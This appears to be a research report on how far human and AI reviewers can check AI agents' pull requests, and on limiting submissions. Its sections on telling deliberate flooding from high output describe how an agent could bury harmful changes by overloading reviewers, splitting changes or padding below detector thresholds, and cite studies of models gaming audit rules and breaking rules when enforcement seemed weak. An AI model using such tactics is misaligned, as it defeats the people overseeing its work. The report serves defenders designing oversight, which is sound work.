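The merge rate could hardly have revealed a problem. The example company's engineer merges 96% of pull requests when she checks them all properly, so if she stopped reading and approved everything, the rate would rise only to 100%. Ordinary changes in the quality of submissions could easily hide a difference that small. A falling merge rate wouldn't show that she was still checking properly either, because submissions could have become worse or more of them could have been abandoned.

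Reverts are more informative, since they respond to faults that got through. If the engineer stopped reading, the faulty share of merged changes would rise from about 1% to 5%. With 500 submissions a month, reverts would rise from one to five a month if people noticed and reverted one in five of those faults. A large firm would see such a jump, so the flat revert rate at the firm in the study is evidence against a sudden, large increase in faults that people notice quickly.

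The study also looked for follow-up repairs. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The extra fixes therefore seem to come mostly from authors being busier in general.

These results don't show that the thinner human review was as good as before. During the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer checked rose from 19% to 84%. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, the new code may have contained fewer faults, or human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Reverts also don't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The revert rate is weakest as a measure when the proposer hides faults deliberately, which is the case that worries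 defenders most, because a fault doesn't lead to a revert while it stays hidden.

A flat rate also hides the growing number of faults that take effect as volume rises. At this firm, revert pull requests per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, according to a model of the effect of AI use.

### When the review budget is one person

Often, the only time available to review an agent's work is one person's spare hours. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 25,264 pull requests that AI agents produced in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. In 19,488 of them, one person both reviewed and edited the agent's work. That is about 77%, though Raida and Hou give 78.9%. The share handled by one person rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes pull requests that one person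 reviewed but did not edit.

Most of these people weren't overloaded, because the median project had only one or two such pull requests in three months. But in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said that even small teams with over 30 agent pull requests mostly relied on one reviewer for each. These projects have little spare review capacity if the agent doubles its output or the reviewer has a busy week. The merge rate was 81.2% with one reviewer and 80.3% with several people involved, but this comparison is no more informative here than at the larger firm. The work also differed, since solo reviewers mostly handled new features and the others mostly handled fixes.

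Some pull requests counted as reviewed may not have been. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses the larger collection of pull requests that Raida and Hou drew theirs from, and reports that 24.2% received a formal review and 39.7% received any review or comment from an account other than the author's. Raida and Hou also counted people who merged or closed a pull request as participants, which may explain much of the difference between their results and these. Some agents submit work through the account of the developer who launched them, so the stricter counts would miss that developer's own checking. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that the reviews AI-generated pull requests did get came mostly from AI agents. A company that wants to know how much human review it has available therefore has to count human reviews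 separately.

These figures are for 2025, and habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agent pull requests that got no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests.

Evidence from organisations that develop AI is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans there reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, their rate fell less, from roughly 50% in early 2024 to about 40%. Human comments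 per thousand lines also fell. Teams can raise the share of changes that get a review just by clicking "approve" more often, so the company should also track the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

### What AI reviewers miss

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can start each review afresh, so as long as the budget lasts, the last pull request of the day gets the same treatment as the first. Its curve therefore depends less on daily load than on the size of the change and how much the company spends on each review.

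The best recent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had found, either before or after merging. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

The AI reviewers were also less likely to catch the bug in larger changes. Each standard deviation increase in size (measured on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of catching it by 0.591. A reviewer that catches 72% of bugs in changes of average size would therefore catch about 60% at one standard deviation above the average and 47% at two. Changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as code, tests and settings, were also harder to review. The size of the whole program had no clear effect once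 Yang and colleagues accounted for the size of the change. These are associations, since the study did not deliberately lengthen the same change, but they suggest that complexity inflation would work on AI reviewers and not only on people.

Kumar and colleagues report a much steeper decline, with the best model's F1 score dropping from 0.657 on changes under 10 lines to 0.043 on those over 150. But all their artificial faults were in changes of 40 lines or fewer, and the longer changes were all real, so their figures don't show how much of the decline comes from length and how much from realism. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using real bugs at every size.

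An automated reviewer can miss a larger share of the issues when a change has several. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports that a reviewer built on Gemini 2.5 Pro found 38% of the issues in pull requests with one issue, but only 9% in those with five or more. With exactly five issues, that would be about 0.45 found per pull request, compared with 0.38 when there was only one. Newer models probably do better. Still, when a monitor finds one issue, the engineer shouldn't assume it's the only one.

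A company can't assume that a published score applies to its own code. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 800 pull requests from two private codebases at a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines (23%, against 46% in the open-source set), so the reviewer needed to know more about the rest of the program. The reviewers sometimes believed misleading descriptions or comments, and the best one ran code in only about one step in ten. The misleading text in this test wasn't an attack, and the scores could be lower against a proposer that wanted to mislead the reviewers.

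Combining human and AI reviewers helps if each checks independently. Because of how Yang and colleagues assembled the open-source set, people had caught half of its bugs before merging. Adding the bugs that Claude Opus 5 caught brings the total to 82.1%. But Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who worked from AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The example company should therefore test its engineer with the monitor's comments in front of her if she normally works that way.

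Some reviewers also have to read the log of what an agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These agents were doing the task, not reviewing it, so the finding is only indirect evidence about monitors, but it suggests that having the relevant text in its input isn't enough to make a model act on it. Wang and colleagues excluded logs of over 200,000 characters, reasoning that neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass.

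### Money, delay or accuracy

AI models read text in tokens, short fragments that average about four characters in English, and their developers charge by the token. At $4 per million input tokens, reading a 100,000-token proposal once costs $0.40, and reading 10,000 such proposals a day costs $4,000.

Real reviews usually cost more, because the reviewer also searches the surrounding code and rereads what it has already seen. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged between 2.4 and 3.4 million input tokens per review, although the median pull request changed only 189 lines. Nearly all of these tokens were repeated text, which costs less, and the average review cost $2.97. At that price, 10,000 reviews a day would cost $29,700, compared with $200,000 at the $20 per review assumed earlier for the monitor.

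The average review took 9.8 minutes. Because reviews can run in parallel, 10,000 a day would need only about 68 running at once. A ten-minute delay matters little for a pull request that might wait hours for a person, but it is the first limit on reviewing an agent's actions that have to happen within seconds, for which ten minutes is far too long.

For the example company, the limit is usually accuracy. A budget of $10,000 a month pays for about 160 reviews each working day at $2.97 each, enough to cover all 96 of the agent's pull requests. If one in twenty pull requests contains a fault and the monitor catches 72% of them, it still misses about 1.3 faults a day, and more if the changes are large. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several AI agents for each review improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. A prompt that encouraged wider exploration improved it by 5.8%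 and cost 10% more, so the company should try better instructions before it buys more computation.

At $20 a review, the same $10,000 budget runs out before the end of the month, so money becomes the first limit. Money also becomes the first limit when volume is high enough, and then a weaker reviewer can be the better purchase. If the company has 10,000 pull requests a month, Claude Opus 5 could review about a third of them on that budget and would catch 24% of all the faults. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that caught 56% of the bugs in the same test at about $0.62 a review, could review every pull request for $6,200 and would catch more than twice as many faults.

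## Telling deliberate flooding from high output

Once a company knows how much its reviewers can check, it can tell when a proposer has sent them too much, but not whether the proposer did so deliberately. Pull request records show who submitted each request and when, which lines it changed and whether it merged. An agent that submits 96 pull requests a day to bury one harmful change could leave the same record as an agent whose operator told it to clear a backlog.

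Andrew Lamb (2026), who maintains Apache DataFusion, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours and that some accounts submitted over 500. He still thinks most of the people involved mean well, since a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects" can produce this volume without any malice. A productivity target can also produce it, as at the firm that ordered its developers to double their output.

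A defender can still look for patterns that would be more common in a deliberate flood than in ordinary high output. Each pattern also has an innocent explanation, so its strength as evidence depends on how thoroughly the defender has tried to rule that explanation out.

### The padding ratio

A proposal's size is a poor sign of deliberate flooding because large jobs need large changes. The padding ratio corrects for this by dividing the number of lines the proposal adds by the number in the smallest change found to do the same job.

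Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small bugs into working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. One function needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. The one-line repair and GPT-5.4's patch passed the same five tests, so the padding ratio is 60/1 = 60. This high ratio is weak evidence of deliberate flooding, because the prompt only asked the model to fix the function and there was no reviewer. Among the models that fixed this bug on every attempt, the median patch added from 2 to 60 lines, depending on the model.

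In ordinary work, the company doesn't know the smallest change that would work and has to search for one. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, trained a small model to rewrite patches more concisely. Across four repair systems, it cut the average patch from 242% larger than the developer's own to 4% larger, without reducing the number of problems solved. Another method is to remove each block of a patch in turn and leave it out if the tests still pass. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, tried this with the tests an agent would have available. It removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and 11% of the shortened patches no longer solved the task. Someone should check that the smaller version does the same job before treating a high ratio as evidence.

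The company should also count tests separately. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. On a standard set of Python bug fixes, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. About 11% of the models' blocks of code were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers', although the developers had the smaller share under a stricter check that also compared the code's behaviour. On longer tasks that added features, most of the extra edits were code.

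Extra material takes time to review even when it is useful. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that a person who gets both code and tests from an AI system has to check that the tests capture what she wanted. She also can't skip the unneeded code, because 89% of such code changed how the program behaved in the study by Goel and colleagues.

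The ratio also works for prose. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert answers to legal questions averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, a ratio of 4.3. Much of the extra length was headings, background and points that nobody disputed. But models that wrote longer answers also tended to be more accurate, apparently because they were more capable. Treating length as suspicious would therefore flag some of the best proposers.

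The normal ratio depends on the agent. Goel and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks of code per task as Claude Sonnet 5, though the two solved about the same share of tasks. The ratio also depends on the operator's instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words across thirteen agents, almost entirely because of the file that described each agent's personality.

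The company can account for both by running the same model on the same tasks with plain instructions. If it pads its output just as much, the operator's instructions aren't the cause. This comparison can't rule out the model itself as the cause, because a model that had learned to overload reviewers might do so with either set of instructions. To check for that, the company needs to compare the model with others.

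Normal length also changes over time. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that average output grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Naito would compare submissions with a fixed set from before AI use became widespread, so that this growth doesn't raise the allowance. That makes sense for measuring reviewers' load, but it would be an unfair test of intent because almost every new model would look suspicious.

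### Duplicates, resubmissions and sensitive files

Near-duplicate pull requests use up review time without adding much. Software can find them by comparing the changed lines, ignoring names and formatting. But a large migration also produces them legitimately. If the company replaces a function that 300 files use, its agent may submit 300 almost identical edits. The company can check this easily because it knows whether it ordered a migration.

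Overlapping work from several proposers is harder to interpret. Lamb describes a series of patches by different authors to one part of DataFusion, each of which added a special case and led to more bugs. People who use similar tools on the same weakness will produce similar patches, so such a series could look coordinated even if it wasn't.

Agents also repeat code that already exists. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that showing agents the full source of their earlier work barely helped them reuse it. Repeated code in a pull request is therefore weak evidence of deliberate flooding, even if the agent could see the original.

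Resubmitting a rejected change gives it another chance to get through. If a proper check catches four faults in five, and a different reviewer checks the same faulty change each time, the change has a 49% chance of being approved within three attempts. But reviewers often reject a change because they want a better version, and an agent that starts each session afresh may have no record of the last rejection. The company should check whether the rejection was in the agent's input and whether the new version addresses the reviewer's objection. An unchanged resubmission to a different reviewer is more worrying than a fifth revision that honestly tries to fix the problem.

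The sign most specific to deliberate concealment is that the agent's changes get larger as the code gets more sensitive. An agent that wanted to hide something in the login system would gain most by padding its changes there. To check for this, the company can label files as sensitive or ordinary before examining any pull requests, then compare the agent's padding ratios in the two groups.

A difference here can also have innocent causes. Sensitive code deserves more tests and more careful error handling, and the company may have asked for both. Models also pad some kinds of code more than others, regardless of what the code protects. Zhu and colleagues found that bugs in conditions, the parts of a program that decide whether to do something, were among those that led models to over-edit most. Permission checks consist largely of conditions, so a model might pad them more for reasons unrelated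 to their sensitivity. The company should therefore compare permission checks with equally complex conditions in code that isn't sensitive.

### Varying the review budget at random

An experiment is a more direct way to look for strategy. The company gives the agent a set of tasks and tells it, at random, that reviewers have either a little time or a lot, keeping everything else the same. A system that is merely verbose should submit about the same amount either way.

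There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind, so the design and predictions here are based on reasoning alone. The invented figures below show how many hours of proper checking each of three kinds of agent might require per day.

| Review time the agent is told of | Merely verbose | Considerate | Aims to overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 8 hours | 12 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
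| 32 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 40 hours |

An agent that changes its output when it learns how busy the reviewer is doesn't necessarily have bad intent, since a considerate agent would also submit less to a busy reviewer. An agent that aims to overload would differ by keeping its review load above whatever budget it was told of, even when that means producing far more than the tasks need.

The company can make the test more informative by also varying what it tells the agent will happen to unfinished checks. An agent that inflates its work when told unfinished checks pass, and stops when told they fail, is behaving as if it had worked out when overloading reviewers would help it.

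The test takes little of the reviewers' time, because the agent can work on a copy of the program and the company can discard the results. The company can estimate the checking time from its records of how long reviewers spent on changes of different sizes. If sizes typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, about 95 tasks under each message would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 50% difference in size. Testing the number of pull requests takes longer, because the agent must be free to choose how many to submit and each day's work yields only one count.

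The wording of the message could produce a false positive. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, edits shrank in all 50 model settings they tried. Models might also treat "The reviewer has five minutes" as a request for brevity. Luo and colleagues found that asking for minimal patches had little effect in whole-program repair, so the effect of wording may be weaker on realistic tasks. A control message that mentions a time limit unrelated to review would help separate this effect from a response to the reviewer's limited time.

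Related experiments suggest that models can react to what they are told about enforcement. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under a rule that required a certified one. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, while several other models still complied every time. But Gemini's compliance also fell, to 40%, when the prompt described the regulation neutrally, without mentioning audits or fines. So when a model reacts to a message about review, it might be responding to the phrasing rather than planning to exploit the reviewer.

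A negative result could also be misleading. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to report which parts of a question had influenced their answers. Under one rule, an auditor with a limited budget concentrated on the parts a model called important, so a model could avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. When the researchers listed the payoff of each possible report, the models overwhelmingly did this, and they switched to truthful reports when the audits no longer depended on those reports. They adapted much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. An agent could therefore ignore a stated review budget in the test and still exploit it once someone pointed out the advantage.

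An agent might also disbelieve the message or recognise the test. And if training had made longer work a habit, the agent would appear merely verbose, even though it overloaded its reviewers just as badly.

### Why most flagged proposers are innocent

Suppose 1% of proposers flood on purpose, and a detector built from these signs catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 proposers, 100 flood on purpose, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct.

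Nobody knows the true share of deliberate flooders, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share that flood on purpose | Rightly flagged, out of 10,000 | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

At a 1% base rate, most of the detector's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.9% of honest proposers. A second test with the same accuracy could raise the share of correct flags from 15% to 77%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The signs in the record often share a cause. A verbose agent working on a migration will produce large pull requests, near-duplicates and probably some resubmissions, so three flags may be little more evidence than one. The varied-budget test is more useful as a second step because steady verbosity shouldn't trigger it.

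The 90% is also too high for a proposer that knows about the detector, since it can keep its padding just below the threshold. Even if the 90% were accurate, a 15% chance of guilt would justify a closer look but not a ban. Banning every flagged proposer would exclude more than five honest ones for every guilty one. The example company has only one agent to judge, but the same arithmetic applies. If it thought there was a 1% chance that the agent was flooding on purpose, one flag should raise that to 15%.

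### Whether intent matters

Naito concludes that institutions should charge for and limit the load a proposer creates, whatever the reason for it. The case is strong, because unread work is a problem that needs fixing whether or not the agent caused it deliberately. The company can also measure load directly, whereas judging intent is uncertain and takes up the reviewing time the company is trying to save. DataFusion's label for prolific authors similarly describes their output without requiring anyone to establish malice.

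But a load limit isn't enough if the agent is trying to exhaust its reviewers. Suppose the company limits the agent to 16 pull requests a day, and the agent includes one harmful change each day for ten days. With a four-in-five catch rate, the engineer stops eight of them on average and two get through, assuming she treats each one she catches as an ordinary mistake and lets the agent continue. If the company recognised the first one it caught as deliberate and stopped the agent, the chance that any harmful change got through would be only 20%.

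The remedy also differs. A verbose model may need only a better prompt. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, adding one sentence about preserving the original code nearly halved GPT-5.5's excess editing at its high reasoning setting. A strategic agent might respond to the same sentence by sending more pull requests or making its explanations more misleading. The company would have to take it out of service, recheck what it had already merged, and find out whether the AI monitor runs on the same model.

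It therefore makes sense to immediately limit the load every proposer can put on reviewers, and to investigate intent separately where the stakes justify it. The faults reviewers catch are probably a better starting point for that investigation than the volume. A fault that gives someone unauthorized access, in code unrelated to the task, is more suspicious than a thousand unnecessary lines.

The agent's stated reasoning may help too. In the study by Okamoto and colleagues, models mentioned the rule they were breaking in their reasoning for 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Those models had been given no particular reason to hide what they were doing, so investigators shouldn't expect an agent that is hiding something to be as open. Investigators should also pick some cases at random, because an agent that knows which signs trigger an investigation can avoid them.

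Deliberate flooding is much easier to tell from high output for a company that runs its own agent, since it can read the instructions, inspect the logs and repeat a task under different conditions. An open-source maintainer usually sees only an account and its pull requests, and has little choice but to manage the load.

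## Limits on the number and size of proposals

The simplest way to reduce the load on reviewers is to refuse work above a set amount. In the earlier example, the engineer catches about 80% of faults when she reviews 16 pull requests a day. If the agent submits 96 and she checks 16 of them properly, she has a 13% chance of catching a single harmful change among the 96. If the company accepts only 16 and merges nothing she hasn't checked, her chance is 80%.

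Whoever sets a limit has to decide what to count, whose proposals to count together, and what happens when a proposer reaches the limit.

### What to count

A company can limit how many proposals are open at once or how many are submitted in a given period. If an engineer is ill for a working week, she comes back to 80 pull requests under a limit of 16 a day, but to only 16 under a limit of 16 open at once, because the agent has had to stop. However, a limit on open proposals stops working when reviewers hurry. If she approves each pull request after two minutes, the agent can submit another each time and get 240 through in an eight-hour day. It therefore makes sense to set both limits.

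arXiv, a public repository where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, does this. It has allowed each submitter three papers under consideration at once since 2024, and on 1 October 2026 it added a limit of two new papers a calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what authors with AI tools should be allowed to do and improves its moderation. Submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month also brought almost 9,000 support tickets. Revisions of papers already posted have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version, so authors can't use endless revisions to get round the limit on new papers.

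Neither kind of count limits the size of a proposal, so the example company also allows at most 400 lines in a pull request. A limit on files would catch some hard-to-follow changes that a limit on lines misses, since a 100-line change spread over 20 files is usually harder to follow than 100 lines in one place.

The company's real aim is to limit the time the engineer spends reviewing. At 16 pull requests a day, the engineer spent 22 minutes on each, or 352 minutes a day. The company could give the agent a daily allowance of 352 minutes of review time and deduct the expected checking time of each pull request. The agent could then submit 16 ordinary pull requests or eight that take 44 minutes each.

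The company has to estimate the review time in advance, which is difficult, but it can base the estimate on past reviews and correct it afterwards. If a pull request estimated at 20 minutes takes 50, the company deducts the extra 30 from the next day's allowance. It should also keep the line limit, because the engineer caught fewer than half of the seeded errors in changes of 400 to 800 lines.

### Whose proposals to count

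A per-agent limit is weak because an operator can start another copy of the agent at almost no cost. Three copies with 16 places each can submit 48 pull requests a day. The company should instead give each person or team one allowance to share among all the agents they run.

An institution that accepts work from the public has less control, because the most it can receive is the limit per proposer multiplied by the number of proposers, which it usually can't control. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match arXiv's record month without breaking the rule. A limit per person is most useful when a few people cause much of the load. According to the news outlet The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

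The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has a similar problem with grant applications. NIH (2025) reports that AI tools had enabled principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Since September 2025, the agency has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator. The limit covers renewals, resubmissions and revisions as well as new applications, so a rejected proposal counts again if it is resubmitted. Only a small share of investigators averaged more than six a year before the limit, so it should have little effect on most investigators.

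Submission limits need a rule for whose allowance a jointly written work counts against. arXiv counts a paper only against the person who uploads it, and the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month this way. If arXiv counted each paper against every author, those ten people could submit only two papers a month as a group, but a professor who contributes to many students' papers would also reach the limit quickly. NIH is stricter, since its limit also applies to researchers who share the role of principal investigator.

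### What happens at the limit

A company that queues proposals above the limit only postpones the overload. arXiv and NIH refuse submissions above their limits, and the proposer has to wait for the next period. The example company could do the same by pausing its agent, since there is no point in writing code that nobody can review yet.

Rejected proposals should normally count towards the limit. If they don't, and the engineer rejects half of what she checks, the agent can submit about 32 pull requests a day under a limit of 16. arXiv counts rejected papers because they also take up moderators' time, but it doesn't count papers that authors delete before publication. A company that copies this exemption should apply it only to proposals that no reviewer has started reading. Otherwise, an agent could withdraw work just before a rejection and try again.

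A limit can also allow extra material if the proposer does extra work. The US patent office tried this in 2007 with a limit on claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent would protect. WilmerHale's *New PTO Director Responds to Complaints and Rescinds Proposed Rules* explains that applicants with more than 25 claims, or more than five independent claims (ones that don't build on another claim), would have had to file a detailed document to support the examination.

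The limit never took effect. An inventor and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline sued, and according to Noonan (2009), a federal court blocked the rules on 31 October 2007, the day before they were due to start. It made the injunction permanent the following April. On appeal, three judges decided that the patent office had the authority to make such procedural rules, but that another part of the package, on follow-up applications, conflicted with patent law. The full appeals court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the office withdrew the rules in October 2009. According to USPTO's *Changes to Practice for Continued Examination Filings* (2009), it did so because many patent users objected to the rules and it wanted measures with wider support.

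This history shows that a public body may need both clear legal authority and some support from the people it limits. A company that limits its own agent needs neither. The history doesn't show whether a limit on claims would have helped examiners.

### Apache DataFusion's limit

Lamb's account of Apache DataFusion is the most detailed description of such a limit in software. The project had about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

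After a community discussion, the project set a limit of three open pull requests at a time for each contributor without write access (permission to change the shared code directly). Drafts don't count, since their authors aren't yet asking for a review. In Lamb's view, besides reducing volume, the limit makes contributors choose which of their changes matter most and explain why, which helps the maintainers decide where to spend their time.

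The volume of proposals had also overwhelmed the project's automated tests. These ran on computing capacity provided by the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, and they used to start within a minute or two. On some days in the autumn, they took more than seven hours to start. DataFusion's most clearly successful change was to run the tests in contributors' forks (their own copies of the project), where they use the contributors' computing quota on GitHub. The wait for tests in the main project then fell back to minutes.

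The maintainers also began closing pull requests that they were unlikely to review. They used a script to find prolific authors who were probably putting in little effort. They closed these authors' pull requests much more readily when review comments went unanswered or the replies were plainly unedited agent output. Under the project's current policy, agents should open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. Lamb had been reluctant to close people's pull requests until he concluded that such contributors were in effect stealing his attention.

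Closing a pull request partly weakens the limit, because the account can then open another. An account that has three pull requests closed in the morning can open three more in the afternoon. A second limit on the number submitted each month, including closed ones, would prevent this.

When Lamb wrote his account in December, the number of open pull requests was still rising, and he didn't expect that to change. This is unsurprising, since 167 accounts with three each are enough to keep 500 open, and new accounts were arriving quickly. The backlog might have grown faster without the limit, but we can't tell from one project's history. A large backlog also doesn't mean that bad code is getting in, because a pull request changes nothing until someone merges it.

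The limit also doesn't ensure that anyone reads the pull requests it allows. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving changes seemingly only because a coding agent had approved them. He now looks through approved pull requests before they merge and asks for changes far more often, which has made some of them much shorter.

| Limit | What counts | Whose proposals | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
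| DataFusion, 2026 | 3 open pull requests, without drafts | Each account without write access | The author waits or keeps the work as a draft |
| arXiv, 2026 | 2 new papers a month, 3 under consideration at once | The person who uploads | The author waits |
| NIH, 2025 | 6 applications a year | Each principal investigator | NIH refuses the application |
| US patent office, 2007 (never in force) | 25 claims, or 5 independent ones | Each application | The applicant files a further document |

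### How proposers get round limits

When the number of pull requests is limited, each one can still get larger. Naito expects submissions to grow denser almost at once in fields where all the work is writing, such as software, and more slowly where each submission requires physical work, such as a clinical trial. If the agent's typical pull request is 100 lines long, it could grow to 399 without breaking either the daily limit or the 400-line limit, and the engineer would have about four times as much code to read. The company can guard against this by using the allowance of reviewer minutes to limit the total load.

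A size limit encourages an agent to split its work, for example by turning a 1,600-line change into four changes of 400 lines. This often helps, because reviewers do better with small changes as long as each makes sense by itself. But splitting can also hide a fault that exists only when the changes are combined. If one change loosens a check and a later one depends on the check still being strict, an engineer who reads them a week apart may approve both.

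To find such faults, someone has to review a proposer's changes together. The company could take all the agent's changes merged into the login system over the past two weeks and have a reviewer read the combined difference between the old code and the new. This may be shorter than the separate changes added up, since later edits often replace earlier ones. Rereading all 160 pull requests from those two weeks would still take much of the engineer's time, so she should concentrate on sensitive files and leave the rest to the AI monitor. The company can also apply its size limit to the combined changes. If four pull requests to the same file total 1,600 lines, it plans the review as it would for one large change.

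arXiv has a similar rule for papers. Its moderators increasingly see studies that authors have artificially divided into several papers, according to The Insider, and arXiv may ask an author of several similar submissions to combine them.

Proposers can also stay within a size limit by making the material denser. For code, the company can put every change into a standard layout before counting lines, so the agent gains nothing by squeezing several statements onto one line. The company can't do much about dense reasoning. Naito points out that a language model can easily rewrite a document to fit a page limit while keeping its scope, which used to take a person real effort. The company will notice the added density only if it keeps recording how long its reviewers take.

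Per-account limits encourage people to open more accounts. Someone with ten accounts could have 30 pull requests open at DataFusion. Naito argues that a limit and identity verification only work together, because people can otherwise evade the limit by creating accounts, and verification alone doesn't restrict anyone. Verified people can still lend their names to others, but the volume then depends on how many are willing to.

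Verifying identities creates personal records, and Naito would keep only a pseudonymous link between the identity check and the submission, for no longer than audits require. An open-source project that welcomes anonymous volunteers would lose some of them if it required verification. It could instead limit new accounts to one open pull request at a time and raise the limit as their work is accepted, though this slows down honest newcomers and won't stop an attacker who is prepared to wait. Verification is easier for the example company, because it issues its agents' credentials and knows who operates each one.

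### A score for the load of each proposal

An institution that receives thousands of proposals from strangers can't have a reviewer estimate the checking time of each. Naito proposes a cognitive cost score that a computer can calculate by counting, without judging whether the content is any good. For a patent application, the features might be its length, the number of claims and the number of references it cites. The score is

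S = ∏ max(1, xᵢ)^wᵢ

where xᵢ is the application's count for feature i divided by the median count in a fixed set of past applications, and wᵢ is a weight that reflects how much the feature adds to review time. The symbol ∏ means that the results for all the features are multiplied together. An application at or below the median in every feature scores 1.

Suppose every weight is 1. Application A has twice the median length, number of claims and number of references, so it scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Application B is ten times the median length but has a fifth of the median number of claims and references, so its features are (10, 0.2, 0.2). The formula raises each 0.2 to 1, so B scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10.

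| Method | Ordinary application (1, 1, 1) | A (2, 2, 2) | B (10, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 6 | 10.4 |
| Plain product | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Naito's score | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Under the plain product, B appears to be less work than an ordinary application, although B is ten times as long. An applicant could add as many pages as they liked and compensate by cutting claims and references. Naito's score prevents this because a low count for one feature can't cancel a high count for another.

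The plain sum gives B a sensible score but doesn't account for features that make each other harder to check. An application with features (4, 1, 1) has a sum of 6, the same as A, but its score under Naito's method is 4, while A's is 8. A's higher score is right if the work multiplies, as it does when an examiner compares every claim with every reference. If an institution's records show that the work is additive, Naito recommends using a sum.

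The institution would also have to use those records to find the weights that best predict past review times from the features of each submission. For code, weights of 1 would probably be too high, because pull requests with more lines tend to have more files, and the score would count much of the same work twice. If a pull request with twice the median lines, files and functions takes only twice as long to check, the three weights have to add up to 1. With a weight of one third each, (2, 2, 2) scores 2 and (10, 0.2, 0.2) scores about 2.2.

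In Naito's design, a submission below a set score goes straight to review if its author is verified and has places left. A submission above that score has to meet an extra cost first. The limit on places is essential because an agent can lower the score by splitting a submission. A pull request with features (2, 2, 2) scores 8, but if the agent can divide it into two pull requests with features (1, 1, 1), the two score 2 in total. Splitting them further doesn't help the agent, since even the smallest proposal scores 1.

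No one has tested a combined score of this kind against actual review times in patent offices, courts or journals, though there is some support for its ingredients. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine. A software company would have to choose and test its own features.

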